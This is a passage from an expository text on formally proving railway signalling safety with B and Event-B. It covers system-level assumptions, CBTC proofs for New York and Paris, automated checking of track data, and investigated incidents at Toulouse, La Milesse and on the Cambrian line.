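If the operator cancels the route while the train is outside the approach zone, the driver sees the red signal from 300 metres away and stops within 240, so r = F − 300 + 240 = F − 60. The train stops 60 metres before the signal, so the interlocking can safely release the switch at once. If the train is already inside the zone, the driver sees the signal change immediately and the train stops within 22 seconds, while the switch is still locked. When the lock expires at 25 seconds, the train is either standing before the signal, so r = x ≤ F, or beyond it, where the detectors keep the switch locked.

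ClearSy's Event-B model of this example has about 80 lines, and Atelier B proves it almost automatically. Its book of assumptions, with the invented figures, might look like this:

| Assumption | In the example | Accident if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers see the signal from further away than their stopping distance | 300 m > 240 m | The driver brakes too late and passes the signal |
| The approach zone is longer than the stopping distance | 300 m > 240 m | The interlocking releases the switch at once although the train cannot stop |
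| The lock lasts longer than the stopping time | 25 s > 22 s | The lock expires just before the train passes the signal |
| Detectors register every train beyond the signal | No figure | The switch moves in front of a train or under it |
| A train that has stopped at the red signal stays there | No figure | The train sets off after the lock has expired |

Suppose that wet rails reduce braking to 0.7 m/s². The train needs 40 + 400/1.4 ≈ 326 metres and 2 + 20/0.7 ≈ 31 seconds to stop. The operator cancels the route when the train is 310 metres away. The approach zone is empty, so the interlocking releases the switch at once. The driver sees the red signal 10 metres later and brakes, but the train passes the signal at 6 m/s and stops about 26 metres beyond it. If the switch lies within those 26 metres, the train may run onto it while the switch is moving.

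The interlocking program met its specification, which was to hold the lock for 25 seconds if the approach zone was occupied and otherwise to release the switch immediately. Its proof is still valid, but the specification was wrong for a train with these brakes on these rails.

The 25-second lock is also too short for a train that may need 31 seconds to stop. At 20 m/s this does no harm, because any train inside the approach zone that cannot stop in time reaches the signal within 22 seconds, and the detectors then take over from the lock. But a train running at 19 m/s, 295 metres from the signal when it changes, passes the signal at about 1 m/s after nearly 28 seconds, when the lock has already expired. The train stops within another metre, so it would probably come to no harm, but engineers who tested the lock only at full speed would not find this case.

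A system-level proof requires someone to write down the assumption that trains always stop within 300 metres and 25 seconds. The proof cannot make this true, but a brake engineer can then check whether it holds in the rain, when the wheels have less grip.

Such checks can also reveal that an assumption is slightly false. Sabatier and Burdy point out that a driver loses sight of the signal a little before F, but the track circuit, an electrical detector for one stretch of track, registers the train only a little after F. If a train is standing with its front in this gap when the operator cancels the route, its driver cannot see that the signal is now red, and the interlocking has not registered that the train is past it. When the lock expires, the interlocking releases the switch, and the driver may set off towards it. The proof remains mathematically valid, but engineers have to place the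 track circuit's boundary very close to the signal and deal with whatever gap remains.

### The Flushing line

ClearSy carried out its first proof of this kind for New York City Transit, on the Flushing line, where Thales was installing CBTC. The work lasted from November 2010 to December 2012 and took several person-years. According to Sabatier and Burdy, the team stated the absence of collisions and derailments in terms of protection zones. At every moment, each train must have a zone with these properties:

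- The train is inside its zone and its own brakes will keep it there if the zone does not change.
- All switches in the zone are locked, and it contains no obstacle.
- No two zones overlap.

The phrase about the train's own brakes is necessary because trains could otherwise collide without leaving their zones. The zone of a train under CBTC control ends at the limit the train has accepted. A manually driven train needs a longer zone. New York has trip stops, devices beside the track that trigger the brakes of a train that passes a red signal, and the zone has to include the longest distance the train could run after its brakes are triggered.

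The proof is by induction. The zones satisfy the three conditions at the start, and every event that lengthens, shortens or splits a zone preserves them. Extending a zone into free, locked track is easy. Shortening one at the front needs more care, because the train may already be unable to stop before the new end, as in the route-cancellation example.

This argument depends on others about the equipment. One shows that a train is always within the stretch of track where its computer places it, and another that trains under CBTC control never pass their limits. A third shows that track is free whenever the trackside computers treat it as free. To prove these, ClearSy examined details such as how the on-board computer counts pulses from the wheel sensors and how slopes affect braking. The proof did not cover the program code, the software's description of the track or the relay diagrams of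 the existing interlocking, although the team used those diagrams to work out how the interlocking behaves as a whole.

Writing down an assumption that seems obvious can reveal cases where it fails. One of the axles that measured a train's speed had brakes but no motor, so it seemed unable to turn faster than the train was moving. Sabatier and Burdy show from the physics that it can. If the axle is turning fast on a slippery rail and the train slows sharply, the axle's inertia may keep it spinning. The team knew this but kept the assumption because experts considered such cases unrealistic.

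Whether an assumption is safe to make depends on how often it is false. The railway's target was less than one collision per billion hours, or one in about 114,000 years. An assumption that could cause a collision by failing must fail at least that rarely. If there are 100 such assumptions, their failure rates must add up to less than one per billion hours, which is an average of less than one per 100 billion hours for each. Event-B proofs don't produce these figures, so engineers still have to work out how equipment fails and how often.

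In its CBTC work, ClearSy found one error only at the last stage, when the engineers were proving the formal model. After an on-board computer triggers the emergency brake, the motors may go on pushing for a moment before the train coasts and the brakes take hold. If the train rolled backwards during that first moment, the calculation of its stopping distance could be wrong. The designers had not noticed this, and neither had the proof team in its discussions with them. The slopes on the real line were probably too gentle for it to happen, but nobody had checked. The error was in the reasoning behind the system, and it may never have been able to cause an accident.

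It is hard to say how many other errors the Flushing proof uncovered, because ClearSy and the designers settled problems as they arose, in teleconferences that took about four hours every two weeks, and there was no list of bugs at the end. The safety specialist Peter Bernard Ladkin complained on a mailing list in 2014 that the public claims about the project were too general for an expert to tell what it had achieved. Mentre (2014) replied there, in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, that the main product was the book of assumptions, written for the railway's own experts. The project had produced no code, and checking that the real equipment satisfied the assumptions was left to the ordinary development process.

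Ladkin had a point, because an outsider can judge the method but not the result. Sabatier and Burdy write that anyone can read such a proof and check its steps, but their own presentation of it to New York's experts took four days and contained confidential details.

The book is also useful only if people keep consulting it. According to ClearSy's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc*, engineers can use the book to recheck the assumptions before the system enters service and whenever the system changes. For instance, a new type of train with weaker brakes could invalidate the proof even if the software stayed the same.

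### Several suppliers, one railway

New York then wanted to buy CBTC equipment from different suppliers and have it work together. Its interface standard divided the work among subsystems. From November 2013 to July 2015, ClearSy proved that any system built to the standard would be safe, given certain assumptions. ClearSy reused the Flushing models and needed less than half the effort, even though, as ter Beek and colleagues note, the interlocking was different.

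This proof depended more heavily on assumptions than the first. ClearSy could not examine the internal designs of suppliers that New York had not yet chosen, so it had to assume that each supplier's equipment would have the properties the proof relied on. It added documents to the standard that told suppliers which properties they had to ensure and under what conditions. Later checks would have to establish whether they had done so. ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020) records that Battelle, the independent safety assessor for the Flushing line and the Culver test track, later hired ClearSy to continue the work at Culver.

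RATP had a similar problem in Paris with Octys, a CBTC system made of interchangeable parts from competing suppliers. Octys had been running since 2010, and ClearSy later began to analyse it with experts from RATP and Siemens. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez, Sabatier and colleagues, 2017) explains why RATP wanted a proof. Every subsystem could satisfy its own requirements while the whole system remained unsafe, and RATP, which had divided up the work, would then probably be responsible.

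One example is a backup for track circuits. A failed circuit shows its stretch of track as occupied, which is safe but holds up trains. Octys therefore also tracks trains by calculation, and the interlocking treats the stretch as free if either the circuit or the calculation shows it as free. This keeps trains moving when a circuit fails, but it delays the detection of trains that are really there. A circuit alone registers a train in about 0.2 seconds, whereas with the backup the interlocking registers the train only once the calculation also shows the stretch as occupied.

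The danger is that a train might leave one circuit before the interlocking registers it on the next. For an instant the train would have vanished, and the interlocking could release a switch in front of it. To rule this out, suppose that the interlocking registers a train at most T_max after its front enters a circuit, and continues to register it for at least T_min after its rear has left. The front enters the second circuit at time t₁, and the rear leaves the first at time t₂. The interlocking never loses the train if

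t₁ + T_max ≤ t₂ + T_min

The time between t₁ and t₂ is how long the train takes to travel its own length, which is shortest for a short, fast train. So it is enough that

T_max − T_min ≤ shortest train length / highest speed

To take invented figures again, if T_max is 3 seconds and T_min is 0.2, the difference is 2.8 seconds. A 75-metre train at 20 m/s takes 3.75 seconds to travel its own length, so the system is safe. But a 40-metre maintenance train at the same speed takes only 2 seconds, so the interlocking could fail to detect it for 0.8 seconds.

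The parameters of Octys satisfied the condition, but according to Déharbe and colleagues, the specification stated neither the condition nor the argument for it. An engineer who later bought shorter trains or slower computers would have found no warning there. The omission was harmless when ClearSy found it, but only because the values happened to be suitable or because a designer had once worked them out without recording the reason.

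Another example also involves cancelled routes. In Octys, a signal turns red when the operator cancels the route in an emergency, but also behind every train that passes it normally. The trackside computer receives the signal change from the interlocking and the train's position from a message that is already a few seconds old, so for a short time it cannot determine whether the train has passed the signal or is still approaching it. Stopping the train whenever this is unclear would cause needless braking in ordinary service, but never stopping it could let a train run onto a switch that the interlocking had released.

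The solution is for the computer to wait before sending a braking command, but only while the train can still stop before the switch unlocks. If a train needs 22 seconds to stop and the switch stays locked for 25, the computer has at most 3 seconds to find out more and get its command to the train. The analysis gave an exact formula for this last safe moment. That also helped suppliers, since each wanted to wait as long as safety allowed.

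ClearSy took precautions against mistakes in the proof itself. If the ordinary-language argument relied on an assumption, the engineers removed that assumption from the Event-B model and checked that the proof then failed. They also read all of the source documents, about a dozen, for anything that contradicted the models. A function mentioned in a remote paragraph might bypass everything they had proved, and there is no quicker way to rule that out. Requirements that the documents marked as safety-critical but the proof never used were also suspicious, because either safety did not depend on them or the team had overlooked something.

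The Octys analysis was still unfinished in 2017. ClearSy (2021) announced that the work had established the system's safety and had led to some points in the specification being completed. It did not say how many, or mention any dangerous fault in the lines already running. This supports the modest conclusion that the specification of a working system was missing statements on which its safety depended.

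### A proven program and the real train

The zone controller in Alstom's Urbalis 400 is the trackside computer that works out where trains are and how far they may go. Alstom developed the controller's program in B, so the engineers started from 12,000 lines of executable code already proved to do what the specification required. But the specification contained algorithms, and B did not guarantee that those algorithms kept trains apart.

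The software surrounds each train with a protection envelope, a stretch of track that it keeps clear of other trains. The proof could show that the program calculated this envelope as specified, but not that the real train was inside it, because the B model contained only the software's record of the train and had no variable for its real position.

ClearSy, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf added one in 2018. Their Event-B model contains both the actual positions of the trains and the envelopes that the software calculates, together with assumptions about how trains can move between one calculation and the next. The engineers proved that the envelope always covers the track that the train occupies. In simplified form, the difference between the two proofs is this:

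Software proof: envelope = the result that the specification prescribes

System-level proof: occupied track ⊆ envelope

RATP had tested for much the same relation on Météor by comparing the real line with the calculated one, whereas the proof on Urbalis 400 covers all movements that the assumptions allow. Leuschel, who took part in the work, says that knowing which properties matter for safety makes it easier for Alstom to change the software later. Neither he nor ter Beek and colleagues report that the analysis found a dangerous error, so it seems to have confirmed that the algorithm was sound. The earlier B proof had not shown this, and it was worth knowing because so many metros use the product.

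In a different project, Thales and the University of Düsseldorf used B to model ETCS Hybrid Level 3, a set of European rules that lets trains follow one another more closely by dividing a stretch of track into virtual subsections. They found more than 50 issues in various versions of the specification, and they used the model to control real trains in a field demonstration in December 2017. The specification went through further versions as a result, so these errors were caught during development, but Leuschel does not say how many affected safety.

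Besides proof, the team used ProB, a tool that runs a model step by step so that people can watch what it does. Leuschel recommends this even for models with a complete proof. When his team ran a fully proven model of a text-parsing algorithm, ProB found that the model's axioms contradicted one another. Jaeger and Hardin demonstrated the same danger with their impossible invariant. In a system-level proof with hundreds of assumptions, there are many chances to make this mistake. Running the model through at least one ordinary train journey shows that the assumptions can all be true together.

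### Why engineers prove safety and test the rest

ClearSy's system-level proofs cover safety properties and leave out functional ones, such as whether trains run on time. Sabatier says this is partly because functional proofs are expensive, but mainly because they achieve little. For example, whether a line can run a train every two minutes depends on how long the doors stay open, how many passengers are waiting, how drivers behave and which equipment has broken down. To prove that it can, an engineer would have to fix all of these as assumptions and include every mechanism that affects the timing. The proof would then cover only one scenario and be little different from a simulation of it.

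A safety property has to hold in every scenario, but its proof can often ignore most of the differences between them. The route-cancellation proof needs upper limits on the train's stopping distance and stopping time, but it doesn't matter whether the train is late or full. Because the proof covers an unlimited number of situations, it can replace tests that nobody could finish.

The Octys models rely on this. They include the rule that a train stops before its limit, but almost nothing about how trains accelerate. A train in the models may speed up at any moment unless it is braking in an emergency. Real trains can move in fewer ways than the models allow, so whatever is safe for the models' trains is safe for real ones too. The same models could not be used to prove that trains run on time, because they also allow a train never to move.

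Railways can separate safety from function in this way because a stopped train is usually safe. On an aircraft, some functions have to keep working or people will die, so designers add backup systems. These multiply the combinations of failures to consider, which makes a proof that covers all of them worthwhile again.

Sabatier and Burdy observe that software proofs usually cover functional behaviour, because software specifications describe it, but such a proof can't establish that the specification describes the right behaviour. A system-level safety proof would not fill this gap. It would not have helped with Lecomte's train, for example, because a train can stop a few metres from the right place at a station without hitting anything. A trial run to the platform would have been enough to find the mistake.

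## What happens when the track data are wrong?

Many of the assumptions in a railway proof are about the line itself. Engineers write train-control software once and configure it for each line. The program contains general rules, such as how to calculate a stopping distance, and uses configuration data to look up where the switches are, how steep the track is and which routes exist. Boulanger and Gallardo write that the data for Météor also included train lengths and constants such as the duration of a computing cycle. All the equipment took its data from a single database, so that trains and trackside computers would use the same description of the line.

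Siemens also reuses its program within a line. According to *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, by Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues, the company divides a line into two to ten sections, each with its own trackside computer, and combines the same proven program with different data for each section.

Engineers who prove the general program do not yet know the data, so their proof has to assume something about them. On Météor, one assumption was that a platform belongs to one station, and another that a controlled switch is either left or right. In B, these could read

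station ∈ PLATFORMS → STATIONS

left ∪ right = controlled ∧ left ∩ right = ∅

The arrow means that every platform has exactly one station. If the data gave a platform two stations, or none, a program that looked up the platform's station would have no defined answer, and the proof would no longer apply to the program.

Siemens writes such conditions in B machines that have no implementation in B. Ada tables supply the contents instead, so these machines mark the boundary between the proved and unproved parts of the software. Someone has to make sure that the tables satisfy the conditions. Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues use track slope as an example. The algorithm for the stopping distance works only for slopes between −5% and +5%, and its proof assumes that all slopes lie in this range. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² on level track needs about 390 metres to stop from 20 m/s on a 5% descent,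 but about 490 metres on a 6% descent.

### One wrong entry

Suppose that an invented station has a passing loop. Going east, a train crosses track circuit 1 and then circuit 2, where switch A leads to either circuit 3 or circuit 4. On circuit 5, switch B joins the two tracks again, and the train leaves over circuit 6. For each switch, a table called *lock* names the circuit on which a train must keep the switch from moving. The program moves switch w only if the circuit lock(w) is free. With *occ* as the set of occupied circuits, engineers can prove

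the program moves w ⇒ lock(w) ∉ occ

This holds whatever the table contains. But people need a different property:

the program moves w ⇒ no train is on w

The second property follows from the first only if the data satisfy a condition:

a train is on w ⇒ lock(w) ∈ occ

The correct table is {A ↦ 2, B ↦ 5}, but someone types 2 instead of 5 for switch B. A train is standing on switch B, so circuit 5 is occupied, and the operator asks for the switch to move. The program looks up circuit 2, finds it free and moves the switch under the train, without violating the property that engineers proved.

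A second table in the database could expose the error. It records which circuits contain switches, here 2 and 5, and every one of them should appear in *lock*:

ran(lock) = circuits that contain switches

With the wrong entry, the left side is {2} and the right side is {2, 5}. The rule fails, and the difference between the two sets points to circuit 5.

### Running the conversion backwards

Engineers describe a line in a form that people can read, and the supplier's tool converts the description into tables for each computer. The conversion can introduce errors too. To find them on Météor, RATP's own tool started from the tables for each device, ran the conversion backwards and compared the result with the original description. If d is the description, g the supplier's conversion and r the reversal, the check is

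r(g(d)) = d

If the description gave circuit 5 for switch B and the embedded table gave circuit 2, the comparison would reveal the mismatch. Boulanger and Gallardo report that reversal alone uncovered "a great many errors", but they don't say how many there were or how many could have endangered a train.

A mistake in the original description passes this check because the mistake comes back unchanged. RATP therefore also wrote down safety properties of the data in a language based on set theory, and a tool tested them case by case. The tool found real problems, as well as acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

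In those cases the data described the line correctly, but the engineers' description of possible lines was too narrow. Such a layout still needs attention. If a proof assumes that each circuit contains at most one switch, and two switches on the real line share a circuit, trains may be safe there, but the proof does not cover that place until someone shows that it holds without the assumption.

### Rules that a computer can check

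RATP's checking program for line 14 had more than 300,000 lines of C++. According to Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel (2012), in *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways*, it was too difficult to maintain or adapt, and RATP did not reuse it for other lines. Checking by hand usually took more than six months for 100,000 items of data and 200 rules. (The later account by Lecomte and colleagues has 1,000 rules, and adds that the data kept changing.)

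RATP then commissioned a general tool called OVADO, which keeps the rules separate from the program that applies them. Engineers write the rules in the mathematical language of B, and OVADO reads the data from spreadsheets or other files and evaluates each rule. In a first test on line 13, it processed 400 definitions and 125 rules in five minutes. Bonvoisin's slides show that RATP also uses OVADO to check the supplier's conversion into embedded data, which was the purpose of the reversal on Météor.

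Proving a program means covering inputs that nobody has listed, but the data for a line are finite and known, so a computer can try every case. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) gives a rule for balises, the transponders that send information to passing trains. Two balises of the same group on the same stretch of track must be at least 5 metres apart. A tool calculates the distance between every such pair and reports any pair that is too close. If it finds none, the rule is proved for that data set.

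The result is no longer valid once someone changes an entry, but Alstom's tool can repeat the check in about ten minutes, comparing up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells with up to 200 rules. It prints a message for every counterexample.

### The San Juan trial

Siemens tested automatic checking on data from the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which has 16 stations and 17 kilometres of line. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues report in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that the software's proof relied on about 300 assumptions about the data. Siemens had been trying to prove these with Atelier B by extracting the data from the finished Ada code, stating them as facts, and turning each assumption into an assertion to prove. But Atelier B's rules often copy parts of the statement they are working on, so the tool ran out of memory on tables with thousands of entries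 and could not handle about 80 of the assumptions. Siemens's engineers checked those by hand, some with huge paper spreadsheets, which took about a month of one person's work.

In July 2008, Siemens sent the University of Düsseldorf 79 files with 23,000 lines of B. The data included 142 constants, the largest with 2,324 entries (Falampin, Leuschel and colleagues, *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models*, slides, 2021). The researchers used ProB, which can run models and search for values that satisfy or violate a formula. They spent five months adapting it to files and tables of this size. In December, ProB checked the harder of two models, with 226 properties and 147 assertions, in about 17 minutes. Later versions needed less than a minute.

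Four assertions were false. One resembles the rule for the invented station. Judging by the French abbreviations in its formula, it requires the circuits listed for the switches to be the same as those marked as containing switches. Circuit 19 was marked as containing a switch but was missing from the lists. Leuschel and colleagues do not say whether this could have endangered a train.

Accounts of the trial differ on how impressive this was. Ter Beek and colleagues write that someone had deliberately corrupted the data for a first test, and that ProB found four errors instead of the expected three. They count the fourth as a real defect that manual review had missed. They don't name the line, but the details suggest it was San Juan. Leuschel and colleagues mention no planted errors. They write that nobody had told the Düsseldorf team the data contained mistakes, that the team at first suspected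 a bug in ProB, and that the four errors turned out to be exactly those Siemens had already found by hand.

The second account is more reliable because it comes from the people who ran the trial, who first presented it the following year. By that account, ProB did only as well as a month of careful checking in San Juan. It did better on line 4 in São Paulo, where it found errors that Siemens's existing process had missed. Siemens had disabled some of the rules in the files for Atelier B because they crashed the prover, and ProB found violations among these. The engineers concluded that the problem was not critical.

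Siemens went on to build ProB into a tool of its own, which cut the checking time per project from two or three days to two or three hours. It also covers the data that trains carry, which nobody had formally validated before. Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues give results for the latest version of each line's trackside data:

| Line | Sections | Assertions per section | False assertions, all sections |
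|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers line 1 | 2 | 1,174 | 22 |
| São Paulo line 4 | 3 | 1,465 | 19 |
| Paris line 1 | 6 | 1,503 | 28 |
| Roissy shuttle extension | 3 | 957 to 1,038 | 0 |

These counts can be higher than the number of dangerous errors, because one rule may fail in several sections and a rule may be stricter than safety requires. Someone who understands the railway has to examine each failure and decide whether to correct the data or accept them as they are. For another part of line 1, the central controller, ProB found 12 problems among 2,024 assertions, and Siemens fixed them before delivery.

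### Checking the checkers

A faulty checking tool could approve wrong data. OVADO therefore has two independent evaluators. Leuschel lists predicateB as the first and ProB as the second. *Checking Computations of Formal Method Tools* (2014) describes another independent program, PyB, which rechecks ProB's results.

ProB's developers also had it search for counterexamples to more than 500 mathematical laws. This exposed bugs in ProB and two in the Prolog system it runs on. One of the Prolog bugs could turn a set containing the empty set into the empty set. Leuschel and colleagues point out that proving ProB's own code correct would not have revealed either Prolog bug, because ProB's code was not at fault.

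ter Beek and colleagues note that the railway software standard puts data checkers in a class of tools whose errors can hide a fault but cannot directly create one in the running software. That is no longer true if the same tool also writes the data. On Paris line 6, according to Badeau, Lamare and Chappelin (2022), the engineering company Systerel used OVADO for the first time to generate configuration data as well as verify them. An error in the generator could put a wrong entry on the line, so the generated data need an independent check of their own.

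### Rules that nobody wrote

Data can satisfy every rule and still describe the track wrongly. If a surveyor records a 6% slope as 4%, the entry passes the check that slopes are within ±5%. Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues mention in passing that the data must also match the actual track. A tool that has only the database cannot confirm this, so someone has to measure the slope.

Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from the standards for ETCS, the European system for controlling trains on main lines. Only 43 can be checked against the track data they use, and they had formalised 22 of these by July 2026. The other 104 depend on the behaviour of the on-board computer, the exact coding of messages or knowledge of how staff operate the line. Lecomte and Germain also added 60 rules that do not correspond to any particular clause in the standards, such as a rule that platforms must not overlap.

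The invented station shows what an omission can do. This time, someone exchanges the two entries in the table, so that it reads {A ↦ 5, B ↦ 2}. Every switch still has exactly one circuit, and the listed circuits are still 2 and 5, the ones that contain switches. Both rules hold, yet the program can now move either switch under a train. The missing rule is that each switch must lie between the two ends of its own circuit:

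start(lock(w)) ≤ position(w) ≤ end(lock(w))

Once an engineer writes this rule, a tool can quickly check every switch on the line against it. Until then, an exhaustive check will report no errors, and a second, independent tool will give the same result, because both use the same list of rules. The missing rule is a specification error, this time in the requirements for the data.

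## Has proven railway software failed in service?

None of the official investigations described below traces an accident to software proved with B. The nearest thing to a failure happened at Roissy airport, where ClearSy had proved the trackside software for the driverless shuttle. On 20 February 2010, in rain and sleet, an operator triggered a train's emergency brake during a training exercise on a 7% slope. The wheels locked, and the train slid for 168 to 184 metres. It had been travelling at 18 m/s and should have stopped within about 147 metres, according to the braking figure in the safety studies for this type of train, called VAL.

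BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, describes the slide in its *Rapport d'enquête technique sur le tamponnement de deux rames du métro automatique* (2016). It reports no collision at Roissy and does not say which of the airport's two lines the train was on. Nothing suggests that a program malfunctioned. The track was more slippery than the safety studies had allowed for.

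### What the public record covers

The reassuring statements about line 14, including Bonvoisin's for RATP, come from organisations that helped create the line. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the line's software still guarantees safety and reliability, but gives no incident figures.

BEA-TT is a more independent source. Its list of recommendations for metros and the RER, the Paris regional network, covers events from 2005 to 2020, and no recommendation concerns train-control software. None of the events happened on Lines 1 or 14, and the only one on an automatic metro was a collision in Toulouse. The list includes Line 4 because of a fire on two trains in 2005, which led to recommendations about circuit breakers and smoke extraction. Other recommendations concern wheel defects, embankments at risk from water and parts that fall off trains.

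The French investigations have not blamed proven software, but this is limited evidence that it has not failed in service. According to BEA-TT's *bilan de l'année 2025*, the bureau learned of nearly 2,700 events that year across all its fields, including roads, waterways and cable cars. It looked briefly at more than 700 and opened nine investigations, none of them on a metro. The bureau has existed only since 2004, six years after line 14 opened. New York's Canarsie line and most of the metros with Urbalis 400 are outside France, so they are outside its remit. Suppliers and operators keep fuller logs of faults and stoppages, but these are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often proven software has misbehaved without causing an accident.

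Investigators have published much more about railways where an assumption, a requirement or the data was at fault. These cases show which kinds of error a proof would have caught, but they aren't examples of proven software failing.

### Toulouse: a wet slope

VAL trains run without drivers, on rubber tyres over metal tracks. The line is divided into blocks, and a train may not enter an occupied block. If the next block is occupied, the train follows a slower speed profile and stops before reaching it. Engineers calculated the safety margin by assuming that the emergency brake slows a train by at least 1.8 m/s² on level track. On a 7% descent, gravity reduces this deceleration by about 0.7 m/s², to about 1.1 m/s².

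On 18 June 2013, just after a thunderstorm, train 39 on line A had trouble braking on the wet track and stopped about a metre beyond its mark at Bagatelle station. Its doors stayed shut, as designed, and it waited for an operator to send it on. The automatic system had detected that the station was occupied and was slowing train 18, which was following, but the tyres did not grip well enough. When train 18 was doing 54 km/h instead of 49, the emergency brake came on and all its wheels locked. It slid about 170 metres through the tunnel and hit train 39 at 10 to 15 km/h. Three people suffered minor injuries.

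BEA-TT put the average deceleration during the slide at about 0.6 m/s². From 54 km/h, or 15 m/s, the assumed and the actual braking give these stopping distances:

15² / (2 · 1.1) ≈ 102 m

15² / (2 · 0.6) ≈ 188 m

Train 39 was about 170 metres away. The safety studies wrongly stated that an emergency brake always achieves a deceleration equivalent to 1.8 m/s² on level track, even in rain and with locked wheels.

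The engineers had considered wet track and locked wheels, but they had tested mainly on level sections and estimated that locking would reduce grip by only 10 to 15%. After the accident, the operator and the manufacturer, Siemens, sprayed water on the slope and tried to reproduce the slide. With locked wheels, the equivalent deceleration on level track varied between 0.8 and 2.0 m/s² under supposedly identical conditions. The tracks' drainage grooves were leading water towards the middle, and 20 years of traffic had polished the metal.

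The operator had been checking the assumption with regular braking tests on wet track, which had given satisfactory results for 13 years, with average decelerations between 2.2 and 2.6 m/s². But it always ran the tests at the same two reference stations, which did not include Bagatelle.

BEA-TT's account of the causes doesn't show whether anyone had proved the software at Toulouse. But a proof of the program would not have prevented the collision, because the program ordered the train to brake in good time. A system-level proof would have included the 1.8 m/s² figure in its book of assumptions, but this might not have helped much either, because the figure was already written down and the experts who would have had to confirm it believed it.

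But experience had contradicted them. In Lille in 1999, a VAL train slid into an occupied block in the rain and stopped 18 metres from the train ahead. The operator recut the grooves on that slope, but later VAL lines kept the original design. Trains slid again at Roissy, and twice more in Toulouse itself, in 2011 and 2012. A book of assumptions could have prevented the collision only if someone had gone back to it after one of these events and crossed out the figure.

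The control system relied on another false assumption, that a train is standing still if its wheels are not turning. When both axles used to measure speed locked, the software treated train 18 as stopped between stations and ordered it to start again. The brakes released for about half a second. BEA-TT could not tell whether the interruption made things worse. In one of the trials, such an interruption let the tyres regain their grip, and the train stopped where it should have.

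The alarm did not go off when train 18 entered an occupied block, because a train had to go 24 metres into the block to trigger it. The detection loop begins 9 metres beyond the boundary, and the transmitter that reveals a train's presence is 15 metres behind its front. Train 18's front was only four or five metres inside. If engineers had proved that the software never records two trains in the same block, that theorem would still have been true at the moment of the collision.

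This also limits what a clean record can show. BEA-TT points out that if train 18 had stopped a few centimetres short of the other train, the damage to its tyres would have been the only trace of the event. The operator had learned of the slides in 2011 and 2012 because passengers reported the noise from the flattened tyres.

### La Milesse: one wrong number

On 22 December 2019, a TGV from Paris to Rennes changed tracks at La Milesse at 165 km/h, over switches whose geometry allows only 100 km/h. The driver had obeyed the cab display, which showed a limit of 170 km/h. BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021) concludes that the train was in no danger of derailing. But a barman lost his balance, and a conductor mentioned the jolt to the driver at Rennes. The error came to light after the driver told his manager the next day.

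The line uses ETCS, in which a trackside computer called a radio block centre sends trains their permissions and speed limits. The signalling plans gave the correct limit for this crossover. At the supplier, now called Hitachi Rail STS, someone typed the plans into a file by hand, a task that took a month of full-time work for the whole line. This person entered 170, the usual limit for crossovers on French high-speed lines. The error then survived every check:

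| Check | Compared with | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the typed file | The plans | Both overlooked it |
| A subcontractor read the converted data | The typed file | The file contained the same error |
| Automatic tools examined the generated code | The converted data | These contained it too |
| Engineers tested the computer on a bench | The plans, but not for speed values | They checked that the computer sent the stored limit, not that the limit was right |
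| Test trains ran on the line | The expected behaviour at transitions between systems | Speed limits were outside the scope of the tests |

In April 2017, one test train should have used the crossover at full speed, but it stayed on the other track for operational reasons. None of the reports on the run mentioned the change.

The first of the two readers found 23 errors in the data for this radio block centre, and the second found 10 more. Suppose that there were N errors at the start and that each reader had the same chance p of noticing any one of them. Then

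N · p = 23

N · (1 − p) · p = 10

This gives p ≈ 0.57 and N ≈ 41, so about eight errors would have remained. The estimate is probably too high, since Hitachi later rechecked the data and found no others. Even so, finding ten more errors on a second reading is a good reason to have a third person read the data.

One checker had noticed the same mistake at two other crossovers with unusually low speed limits, and had it corrected. That checker did not work on the data for La Milesse, and the company had no procedure for sharing such discoveries. Another employee, who did work on the La Milesse data, told the investigators that he had assumed all switches on high-speed lines could be crossed at 170 km/h, and had expected later tests to fill any gaps.

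Hitachi's technology for these computers did not include formal methods, and BEA-TT found no fault in the generic program. Proving that program would have made no difference, because it correctly sent the number in its table. What was missing was a rule about the data:

for every crossover c: limit(c) ≤ highest safe speed for the type of switch at c

On this line, for instance, switches with an angle of 1 in 21 allow 100 km/h, and those with an angle of 1 in 46 allow 170 km/h. A data checker of the kind that RATP and Siemens use could apply the rule to the whole line at once if it took the switch types from an independent source. If it compared the code only with the typed file, it would repeat the supplier's mistake. A system-level proof would have listed the rule as an assumption, which others would have had to check. BEA-TT recommended that Hitachi study formal methods for this purpose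 and invited other suppliers to do the same.

Hitachi's independent assessor, Certifer, had judged the process adequate for the highest safety level. BEA-TT disagreed because nobody had validated the speed limits against the plans. Some of the experts it interviewed said it was unrealistic to test every combination of signalling conditions. BEA-TT accepted that test trains could not cover them all, but did not accept this as a reason for failing to check a single number against the plans.

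### The Cambrian line: an outdated screen

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales also receive their speed limits by radio, from equipment that the same supplier installed when it was called Ansaldo STS. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Signallers entered the restrictions at a terminal, and a server passed them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre lost them whenever it restarted, so the server had to send them again.

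*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2019) describes what went wrong. Late on 19 October 2017, equipment on a train requested a stretch of track that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted, as its designers intended in such a conflict. The part of the server's program that should then have sent it the speed restrictions had failed, probably because of a corrupt database. That part also updated the signallers' screen, which therefore still showed the restrictions as they had been before the restart, with green flags. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as required, found that everything matched, and let the trains go.

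The next morning three trains ran over the line without anyone reporting a problem. The driver of the fourth noticed something was wrong after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. There was no accident. Staff failed to save the event logs while restoring the service, so RAIB can call the corrupt database only the probable cause.

The safety of the restart depended on a short argument:

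restrictions in force ⊆ restrictions on the screen

restrictions on the screen ⊆ restrictions in the radio block centre

therefore, restrictions in force ⊆ restrictions in the radio block centre

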